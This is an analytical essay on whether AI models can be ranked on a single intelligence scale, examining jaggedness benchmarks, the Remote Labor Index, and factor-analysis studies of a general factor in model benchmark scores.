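Kelly's essay also denies that people have general-purpose minds. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, made the same claim on a podcast in December 2025, saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he thinks the term really means human-level intelligence and that humans are highly specialized. His example is chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough of the tree of possible moves in memory. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) includes his remark that we look general to ourselves because we judge by the problems we can imagine.

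Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, which is the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he argued that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was impressed that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all.

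The Technium answered this argument eight years earlier. All universal computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, and in practice these limits decide what a mind can do. Hassabis's sense of "general" also doesn't support a ranking. If it means being able to learn anything in principle, all general systems rank equally. They could be ranked by how much time and data they need, but one system might need less for languages and another less for geometry.

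LeCun's claim mainly supports Kelly's third premise. In a follow-up quoted in Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*, he objected to using "general" to mean "human level". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* describes a February 2026 paper in which he and three co-authors argue that evolution specialized us and that we cannot see our own blind spots. If so, a test that covers only what people do well has no special authority. But two specialists can still be compared wherever their fields overlap, and one mind can be less specialized than another. LeCun's critics make this last point when they call people generalists compared with calculators.

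### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Generality might then be a better thing to measure than intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose this, and separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI:

- Generality: a system should perform well across many tasks. They define its score as its expected performance on a task drawn at random from some distribution Q.
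- Stability: a fixed set of tasks represents what matters.
- Realism: success on the tasks comes from an underlying property, intelligence, that the system has.

They argue that evaluation needs only the first. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for its average performance across all three sports and succeeds. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the three sports place conflicting demands on the design. But the thought experiment assumes this last failure, so it can't show whether the abilities of AI systems have a common source, which has to be tested with data.

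This average still depends on the weights in Q. Dhar and colleagues recognize that it can also mislead, since two systems may have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore also look at how success declines as tasks get harder, and measure generality as 1/S, where S is the spread of a system's successes over the range of difficulty.

Under this measure, a more capable model can score as less general. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another solves everything up to difficulty 4. The second solves everything the first does and more, but its generality is about 0.43, compared with 1.22 for the first, because its successes cover a wider range of difficulty. Generality in this sense describes how predictable a system is and doesn't replace a measure of how much the system can do.

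Choosing Q for a purpose does help. A hospital and a law firm could each weight tasks by how often their staff perform them, and "better for this hospital" would then have a clear meaning. Kelly's third premise still holds in that neither weighting is correct for intelligence as such, but many comparisons between systems don't need a weighting that is correct in that sense.

### Jaggedness

AI test results can check Kelly's second premise more directly than his others. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe how the best language models solved complex mathematical problems but failed at very easy ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. In *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traces the wording to a 2023 paper on a "jagged technological frontier", co-written by Ethan Mollick, a professor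 of entrepreneurship. Mollick and his colleagues had found that AI could easily do some tasks but not others that seemed similarly difficult.

A model is jagged if its abilities are uneven relative to people's. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric concept, since a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the human population would count as smooth. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, capping the result to limit the effect of extreme scores. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values across tasks. A model that scores two standard deviations above the human average on every task therefore has an index of 0, as does one that scores two below.

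Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, for an index of 0.91. Ranking the earlier model against the human averages requires weighting the two tests, but the later model beat both the human average and the earlier model on each test. Jaggedness therefore doesn't rule out a clear order among AI systems, since they may share the same strengths and weaknesses while one is ahead on every test.

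The table covers four tests with human baselines. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, ARC-AGI-1 has the visual puzzles just mentioned, OSWorld has computer tasks, and ClockBench has pictures of analog clocks. The clock figures come from The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* and Stanford HAI.

| Test | Earlier AI result | Later AI result | Human baseline |
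|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% (late 2024) | 93% (2025) | 81.2% (experts) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 75% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 64.2% |
| OSWorld | about 12% | 66.3% | about 72% |
| ClockBench | 13.3% (2025) | 50.6% (March 2026) | about 90% |

In early 2026, the best AI systems were well above experts on hard science questions and far below ordinary people at telling the time. The clock result came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, which scored 50.1% according to Stanford HAI's summary and 50.6% according to its main text. The size of the mistakes differed even more. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' was between one and three hours. No ClockBench score for a later model appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the models of autumn 2026 have caught up with people.

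The sizes of these gaps can't be compared, since a point on GPQA may not be equivalent to a point on ClockBench. But each side leads on at least one benchmark, so neither is better on all of them.

### Proofs and freelance projects

The contrast looked even starker in November 2026, when a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Mollick (2026) notes in *The Organizational AI Gap* that betting markets had expected a proof in 2035. The hypothesis was one of several famous problems that AI helped to solve that year. In the same month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. This benchmark gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often human judges rate the result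 at least as good as the professional's.

The proof and the 41% on the Remote Labor Index are different kinds of result, so they should not be read as one system's scores in mathematics and office work. The proof is a single best result. Researchers choose which problems to attempt, can try many times and publish when an attempt succeeds, so a model could produce such a proof even if it had failed on a thousand other conjectures. The index gives a success rate on a fixed set of projects, and every failure lowers it. A mathematician also contributed to the proof, while the index tests an agent working alone.

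The two results also have different human standards. No person had proved the Riemann hypothesis, while the passing mark on the index is the professional's own work. To compare the two abilities fairly, a researcher would need samples of both open problems and projects, the same number of attempts at each, and scores for people working under the same conditions.

The index is more informative when its scores are compared over time. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in October 2025. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%. Agents still fail to match the professional on most of the projects, but the share they can do has risen more than eightfold in thirteen months.

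### From simple errors to taste and judgment

Mollick's accounts of jaggedness have changed as models have improved. In April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he described the best models as a "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), superhuman in many areas but so unreliable that it often took human expertise to find out where they worked. By November 2026, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he was calling Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he meant as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He wrote that the remaining unevenness was no longer about simple errors and was harder to describe.

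In one test, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result, and neither did several other AI models. He thinks the work would have taken people months. But the first version was a dull fifteen-week website with exams, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but it never noticed one by itself.

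He also asked for an original study in entrepreneurship research. Fable found a good question, whether cheaper registration creates more real businesses, and used fee changes in Colorado and the United Kingdom to answer it. The design impressed him, but the paper was 182 pages long because Fable added a new analysis for every criticism and cut nothing.

These are one expert's impressions, and Mollick wonders whether some of the failures come from his own taste or from vague instructions. The failures are also harder to score than misread clocks, because nobody has a good rule for deciding when a paper is too long or a course is joyless. This is partly why the gap is hard to measure.

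Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found a similar weakness in November 2026. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI and judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

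A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best when a computer can check the result automatically, as it can for mathematics and code. Such a weakness in the training method would affect all open-ended work and could last for many generations of models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks also favor clear-cut tasks, because a machine can mark them, and therefore overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI completes are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest.

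This evidence does not easily support calling the gap "growing". Models could be improving at both kinds of task, as the Remote Labor Index suggests. Showing that the gap is growing requires a way to compare progress in mathematics with progress in judgment. One could record when AI reaches the level of human experts on each kind of task and check whether the delay between those dates gets longer.

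### Gaps that close and gaps that last

A gap that later closes is weak evidence for Kelly's argument, because it may only mean that abilities arrive at different times, as the ability to solve the visual puzzles did between two versions of Gemini. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes for the single problem that holds back an entire system. Solving that problem can suddenly improve a whole category of work.

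Whether a closing gap counts against independent abilities depends on why it closes. If models got better at reading clocks simply because they got better at everything, that would count against independent abilities, but if they improved only after developers trained them on clocks, it would count for them, even though the scores rose together. In a study that Stanford HAI describes, researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial images of clocks. The models got better at familiar designs but still failed on real photographs and on dials with distorted shapes or thinner hands. A benchmark made of familiar clocks would have shown the gap closing even though most of it remained.

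Some weaknesses also come back. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, a fault he had thought was in the past. This is so far one reviewer's judgment of one model, but if other testers confirm it, one ability fell behind while others improved, which we would not expect if progress followed a single line.

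Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever abilities it lacked. The gap in open-ended work currently seems the most likely to persist. If it does, it would add one dimension to the scale, while Kelly speaks of hundreds. Two dimensions would leave some pairs of systems unranked, but ranking would still often be possible. If the two abilities are independent, one system leads on both in half of all comparisons between systems of the same generation.

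## The general factor in AI test scores

AI models that do well on mathematics tests usually do well on programming and general knowledge tests too. This contradicts Kelly's second premise, that abilities vary independently. If they did, a model's score on one test would not help predict its score on another. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and since 2023 several research groups have applied the psychologists' methods to AI. These studies are the main statistical evidence for a single scale, but the strength of the pattern depends heavily on which models and tests they include.

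### From a table of scores to one factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. For every pair of tests, they calculate a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the scores on the two tests rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. If every pair of tests has a positive correlation, the scores form a positive manifold.

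The next step is to find one number per model that preserves as much as possible of the differences between models. The researcher first rescales each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each test then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so K tests have a total variance of K. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. The component's share of the total variance is its own variance divided by K.

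Take three tests that all correlate at 0.7. By symmetry they get equal weights. The plain sum of the three scores has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.7 = 7.2, because each test contributes 1 and each of the three pairs contributes twice its correlation. Shrinking the weights until their squares add up to 1 divides this by 3, which leaves 2.4. The first component therefore has 2.4 of the total variance of 3, or 80%. For K tests that all correlate at r, the same calculation gives:

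Share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Real correlations are uneven, but putting their average into the formula usually comes close.

| Correlation between tests | 4 tests | 12 tests | 27 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 54% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 73% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 91% | 90% |

Every table of scores has a first component, even if the tests are unrelated. When there are few tests, the arithmetic alone makes its share of the variance large. A share of 63% from four tests corresponds to the same average correlation as a share of 52% from 27 tests.

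When all the correlations between tests are positive, every test must have a positive weight in the first component, so the positive weights are not a further sign of general ability, as researchers sometimes imply. Suppose two tests had positive weights and a third had a negative one. The variance of the weighted sum includes a term for each pair of tests, equal to twice the product of their weights and their correlation. The terms for pairs that include the third test would be negative. Changing the sign of the third weight would make those terms positive and leave the others unchanged, which would increase the variance. The original weights therefore couldn't be those of the first component, which has the greatest variance.

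Many studies use factor analysis instead of principal components. Factor analysis models only the variance that tests share and leaves out whatever is specific to one test, including measurement error. When all the tests correlate at r, a single factor accounts for a fraction r of the total variance, so the three tests above would give 70% instead of 80%. Researchers call the result of either method a general factor, but the percentages aren't quite interchangeable.

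### The human general factor

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, proposed that a single variable, which he called g, underlies the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the complexity scientist David Krakauer (2026) reports that later research found that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human scores. He also reports that when psychologists independently built sets of tests to measure supposedly different abilities, the general factors from those sets correlated with each other above 0.95.

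The second result matters more than the first for a single scale, because it means that a person's place on the general factor hardly depends on which set of tests a psychologist uses, as long as the set is broad. The result holds for people taking tests designed for people, but it may not hold for machines.

A general factor is also compatible with narrower abilities. The standard model of human intelligence is a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems and acquired knowledge below it, and more specific skills below those. If g accounts for half of the variance in test scores, the other half comes from these narrower abilities and measurement error, so two people with the same g can have very different strengths.

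### General factors in AI models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023) analyzed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and included several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Most of the correlations between tasks were positive, and the average was 0.56, which by the formula corresponds to a first component that explains about 58% of the variance. But the researchers concluded that three factors described the data better. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modeling, meaning predicting the next piece of a text (31%), and reasoning (17%).

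The same table can yield both a first component that explains 58% of the variance and three factors of this size, because factor analysts often rotate their factors to line each one up with a cluster of similar tasks, which divides the shared variance among them. The three factors were positively correlated, at 0.22 to 0.51. Some results did not fit a single ranking, however. The models BLOOM and GPT-NeoX were the best at predicting text but mediocre at comprehension and reasoning. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse. With only 29 models, the main analysis fitted the data poorly, although a second method, better suited to small samples, found the same three factors.

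A much larger sample produced a stronger general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After removing many near copies, they reported results for 591. All 66 correlations between their 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They note that the average correlation in people is 0.45 to 0.50.

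Ilić and Gignac suggest that part of this difference comes from better measurement. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so chance affects its score less. When they used only the six shorter tests, the average correlation dropped to 0.63. Their tests were also less varied than a human intelligence test. None involved spatial reasoning, and nine of the twelve came from one collection of exam questions, MMLU. Three scores for knowledge of ethics, health and miscellaneous subjects correlated with each other at 0.98 to 0.99, about what one would expect from parts of the same exam.

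Epoch AI compared a more varied set of 15 benchmarks using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models and so work even if a point isn't worth the same everywhere on a test. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of a test made surprisingly little difference. If scores follow bell curves, two tests with a rank correlation of 0.79 put a random pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for a correlation of 0.68.

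The clearest result for current models comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and each benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.

If ten abilities are independent, one system leads another on all ten in only 1 of 512 pairs. If the ten scores instead follow bell curves and all correlate at 0.75, this happens in about 40% of pairs. At a correlation of 0.5, which is typical of human test scores, it happens in 18%. A strong general factor therefore makes clear rankings far more common than Kelly's premise would allow, but in more than half of all pairs the weaker model still wins on at least one test.

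The factor also reflects only the tests used to derive it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing figure in a pattern. The models' scores correlated at just 0.09 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. One low correlation across ten models is weak evidence, but it suggests that a different choice of tests could produce a weaker factor.

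### Why studies count different numbers of factors

The number of factors varies more across studies than the pattern of positive correlations does. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) kept five factors for 19 groups of difficult language and reasoning tasks, such as tracking objects as people swap them or picking the film title that fits a list.

| Study | Tests | Factors | Largest factor |
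|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 27 varied language tasks | 3 | 33% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12, nine of them from one collection | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% of variance |
| Kearns | 19 language and reasoning tasks | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 standard benchmarks | 1 | 75% of variance |

Factors describe differences within a particular group of models. The ADeLe Team, whose method rates tasks by their demands on 18 abilities, points out that an ability which all models share, or all lack, cannot appear as a factor. If every model in the group could read English perfectly, reading English would explain none of the differences between them. A new factor can therefore appear when some developers find a way to teach a skill, and disappear once all of them have.

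The ADeLe Team also thinks it is inconsistent to call language models jagged while saying they have only one to three underlying abilities. But their jaggedness is relative to people, so models that share an uneven profile can still differ from one another along a single factor.

The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. A factor for a skill will appear if there are several tests of that skill rather than just one. In Kearns's data, scores on questions about a table of penguins correlated at 0.93 with scores on questions about colored objects, because both involve looking up attributes in a list. Scores on judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible correlated at only 0.11 with scores on working out who is lying in a chain of statements.

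Researchers also use different rules for deciding when to stop adding factors. A common one, parallel analysis, shuffles the scores in each column to remove any real relationship between tests, then keeps only the factors larger than those in the shuffled tables. In Ilić and Gignac's data, this rule pointed to one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly and a two-factor model was unstable. They settled on a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading, though other researchers could reasonably have chosen differently.

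The number of factors does not always show how unequal they are. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) uses a measure that accounts for this, called effective dimensionality. It is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the components. The result is 1 if one component has all the variance, and K if K components share it equally. The three tests that correlate at 0.7 have components with variances of 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so their effective dimensionality is 9 / 5.94, or about 1.5.

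Sha and Zhao applied this to 22 benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on Hugging Face, reports six scores for each model, but across 4,576 models these scores have an effective dimensionality of only 1.7, with 75.6% of the variance in the first component. Two of the six tests ranked the models almost identically. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, covers 14 subjects, and scores in different subjects correlate at 0.95 on average. A model that scores higher than another in economics nearly always scores higher in biology too, which is far from true of people.

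At the other extreme, the programming benchmark BigCodeBench had an effective dimensionality of 29. Its tasks look alike, but different models failed at different ones. Most of this apparent variety is noise, because the measure overestimates dimensionality when tasks are scored pass or fail. Only about eight components were larger than in shuffled data, and when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, only the first component and, to some extent, the second matched across the halves. Effective dimensionality also depends on how finely the scores are divided. Breaking the leaderboard's six scores into 43 and using a subset of 188 models raised it from 1.7 to 4.5.

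### The rise and fall of G

Krakauer argues that AI had a strong general factor, which he calls G, and that it has been weakening since 2024. His table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of its cells are empty, because developers rarely test new models on old benchmarks and the new benchmarks didn't exist when the old models came out. Among eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations are positive, and they average 0.82.

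Nineteen models have scores on all five of Krakauer's core benchmarks, which are MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval (short programming tasks), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH (competition mathematics). The first component accounts for 90% of the variance. Krakauer converts each model's position on it into a score from 0 to 100, with 0 set by the weakest model in the sample. The scores rise with release date. Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat gets 0, GPT-4 gets 58, GPT-4o gets 86, and the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 get 100.

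He then divides the models into four periods and repeats the analysis within each, leaving out GPQA Diamond so that more models qualify.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

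Krakauer thinks G peaked when all the companies were taking the same approach, training larger models on more data, and fell as they began to specialize. Some built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and others concentrated on programming or tool use. He thinks a second dimension may be emerging that separates deep search, which helps with hard mathematics and science, from broad recall.

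Krakauer also checks how much of G comes from newer models being better at everything. For each benchmark, he fits a straight line to the scores by release date and analyzes how far each model lies above or below it. On the five core benchmarks, the first component drops from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remain positive, with an average of 0.71. Models that score above the trend on one test tend to do so on the others. When each period is analyzed separately, the first component on the same five benchmarks is 92% for 2023–24 and 77% for mid-2024. Krakauer treats the two 77% figures as agreeing and concludes that 77% is the true strength of G once the general improvement is removed.

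### How much the periods can show

The most striking figure in the table, 64%, comes from only four models. In Krakauer's parallel analysis of the larger groups, shuffled scores for seven models and four tests gave a first component of 64% or more in 5% of cases. With four models, chance would produce such a share more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with no general factor in this period, but also with a strong one that the small sample obscured.

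The evidence for a second dimension is no better. Krakauer reports a variance of 1.88 for the second component in this period, above the customary threshold of 1. That figure can't be right, because the component variances for four tests add up to 4. The first component accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44 for the second. When scores from groups of seven or eight models are shuffled, the second component's variance exceeds 1.44 in more than 5% of cases. Krakauer accepts that the second dimension is only suggestive until there are more data.

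The fall from 92% to 80% was measured on larger groups, of eight and seven models, but these are still small. A single correlation of 0.90 from eight models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.73 from seven models has one from slightly below 0 to 0.96. Averaging over six pairs of tests narrows these ranges only a little, because the same few models appear in every pair.

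The fall also doesn't appear when Krakauer pools the models. When he added them to the four-benchmark analysis one at a time, in order of release, the first component's share never went below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. Krakauer argues that the early models, which are bad at everything, dominate the pooled figure and hide the later decline. That is a fair point about the pooled figure, but leaving those models out lowers the figures for single periods by the same effect.

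### What a narrower range does to correlations

The correlation between two tests depends on how large the differences in ability between models are relative to the variation peculiar to each test. Correlations are therefore higher in a group that contains both very weak and very strong models than in a group of about equally strong ones. The made-up scores below show how large this effect can be.

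| Group | Model | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | A | 25 | 15 |
| Earlier | B | 35 | 45 |
| Earlier | C | 55 | 65 |
| Earlier | D | 85 | 75 |
| Later | E | 65 | 55 |
| Later | F | 65 | 75 |
| Later | G | 75 | 85 |
| Later | H | 95 | 85 |

Every model's two scores differ by 10 points in both groups, so the later models are no more specialized than the earlier ones. But the earlier models' averages range from 20 to 80, while the later models' range only from 60 to 90, so the correlation between the tests is 0.90 in the earlier group and 0.67 in the later one. For four tests with these correlations, the first component would explain 93% of the variance in the earlier group and 75% in the later one. If we pool all eight models, the correlation is 0.90 again.

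Krakauer found a similar pattern, with a high share at first, a lower one later and a high one for all models together. This doesn't prove that a narrower range of ability caused his result, but his data make it plausible. His first large group covers thirteen months and his second only six, so ability had more time to change in the first. The average score on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room below the maximum. If chance variation stayed the same, a 45% reduction in the spread of ability would explain the whole drop in average correlation from 0.90 to 0.73.

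The drop after removing release dates has a similar explanation. The date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Suppose it accounted for 60% in every benchmark, and that all of this variance reflected general ability. If the first component explains 90% of the variance across five tests, their average correlation is about 0.875. Removing the variance due to date would lower that correlation to 0.69 and the first component's share to 75%. Krakauer found 77%, which is about what an unchanged general factor would produce, so the drop is no sign that G has weakened.

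Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations are negative once he subtracts the first component, which he interprets as models gaining one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If five tests all correlate equally, removing the first component leaves every pair correlated at −0.25, whether or not models make such trade-offs, and the average in his data is −0.24. The variation around that average is more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and the easier GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests two clusters of related skills beneath the general factor.

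He considers the most consequential result to be a change in the weights that make up G. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the analysis of the five benchmarks turns the direction of the first component by 6.4 degrees, several times as much as adding most other models does. The old and new weights nevertheless have a similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical. A change of that size would hardly alter the ranking of a typical set of models.

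Krakauer's data better support a finding he mentions only in passing, that the first component was much larger than in shuffled scores even among seven models released within six months. Shuffled scores matched it in about 1 in 2,000 cases. These models had little time to improve together, so the general factor is more than a side effect of progress.

Kearns reached a similar result for model size. The average correlation among the 19 groups of tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) could predict. Models of the same size therefore still tend to be good or bad at many things at once. By the formula, the drop in correlation would lower the first component's share of the variance from about 66% to 51%.

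The effect of range also makes it unsafe to compare the strength of the general factor in AI with the human figure. Epoch AI notes that results on one of its benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A human sample with a comparable range would have to mix small children with professors, and its first component would explain far more than 60% of the variance. The higher figures for AI may therefore reflect how quickly the models improved more than how unified their abilities are.

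### Rankings among similar models

Models of roughly equal overall ability are the hardest to rank on a single scale, and a general factor calculated over a wide range of ability is of little use for comparing them. Sha and Zhao found a case where the choice of models reversed the sign of a correlation. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, correlated at about 0.5. Among 188 mostly well-known models the correlation was −0.64, so models that were better at mathematics tended to be worse at MuSR. Allowing for model size barely changed this.

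One possible cause is how the 188 models entered the group. If a model can become well known for excelling at either mathematics or general reasoning, the group will contain many models that are good at only one of them. Whatever the cause, someone choosing among these models would face a real trade-off that the full leaderboard doesn't show.

Sha and Zhao also sorted all the models by average score and calculated effective dimensionality in groups of 500. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Grouping models with similar averages itself lowers the correlations between tests, possibly more in some groups than in others. Still, the groups are far larger than Krakauer's, and Sha and Zhao rescaled the scores within each group to rule out an effect of tests becoming too easy. This is the best evidence so far for Krakauer's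 idea that the strongest models have begun to differ in kind, but it comes from a leaderboard launched in 2024 for openly available models and may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026.

The leaderboard can also be used to check whether almost any reasonable weights give almost the same order. Dropping MMLU-Pro, the most redundant of the six tests, left most of the ranking intact. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth place. Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 sets of random weights for the six tests. The model that led under equal weights, which ranked 441st in mathematics, lost first place in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. With weights closer to equal, the leader changed in 12% of trials.

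## Why scores on different tests rise together

A general factor describes how scores rise and fall together but doesn't explain why, and forecasts depend on the cause. If one ability lies behind every score, a model that improves at mathematics should also improve at tasks it hasn't been trained or tested on. If developers are raising many separate abilities at once, test scores could keep rising while other abilities don't improve. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about which kind of cause produces the pattern in people.

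### Three explanations of the human pattern

Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of "mental energy" that every mental task draws on, so he saw g as a cause of the scores. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without such a cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a sample of them.

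Suppose people have 100 independent abilities, each with a variance of 1, and a test score is the sum of the abilities the test uses. Two tests each use 60 abilities and have 36 of them in common. Each score then has a variance of 60, and the covariance of the scores is 36, because only the shared abilities contribute to it. The correlation between the scores is therefore 36/60 = 0.6, even though no general ability affects them.

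The overlap of 36 is what random selection would produce on average. If each test takes 60 of the 100 abilities at random, each ability in one test has a 60% chance of being in the other, and 60% of 60 is 36. Twelve such tests would correlate at about 0.6 with one another, and their first component would explain about 63% of the variance.

Spearman's theory can produce the same table. If every test correlates with g at 0.77, any two tests correlate at 0.77², or about 0.6. In Thomson's version, the sum of all 100 abilities also correlates with each test at 0.77. That sum is a real quantity and would be useful for prediction, but it is only the total of the separate abilities and doesn't cause them.

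A more recent theory holds that abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) calls this mutualism. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading then adds to the child's vocabulary.

If two abilities would each reach level 8 on their own, but each also gains a third of the other's level, both settle at 12, because 8 + 12/3 = 12. If one would instead reach 16 on its own, it settles at 21 and the other at 15, so the extra 8 adds 9 to the first ability and 3 to the second. Across many children, if the levels the two abilities would reach on their own are unrelated and equally variable, the final levels again correlate at 0.6.

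*The Wiring of Intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach to networks of facts and procedures that become connected as a person develops. As Krakauer summarizes their view, g is an index that describes such a network but does not cause anything in it.

The three theories can fit the same scores, but they make different predictions about what happens when someone trains for one test. On Spearman's theory, training helps with other tests only if it raises g itself. On Thomson's, the benefit depends on how much the tests overlap. Raising each of the 60 abilities behind one test by one unit adds 60 points to that test and 36 to the other, which shares 36 of those abilities. Mutualism predicts that the benefit also spreads, more weakly, to abilities the training never touched. Psychologists can't easily run this experiment on people, who differ in many ways and can't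 be reset, but AI researchers can train identical copies of one model on different things.

### Deep and contingent worlds

After Google released Gemini 3 with a table showing it ahead on nineteen benchmarks, Epoch AI asked what explains the general factor in AI. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores used to calculate the ECI. It includes benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

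The first component explained about half of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5. That correlation is weaker than in most of the studies of AI so far, probably because the tests were more varied, ranging from competition mathematics to computer-aided design and video games. The largest benchmark weights were similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so no single subject dominated the component.

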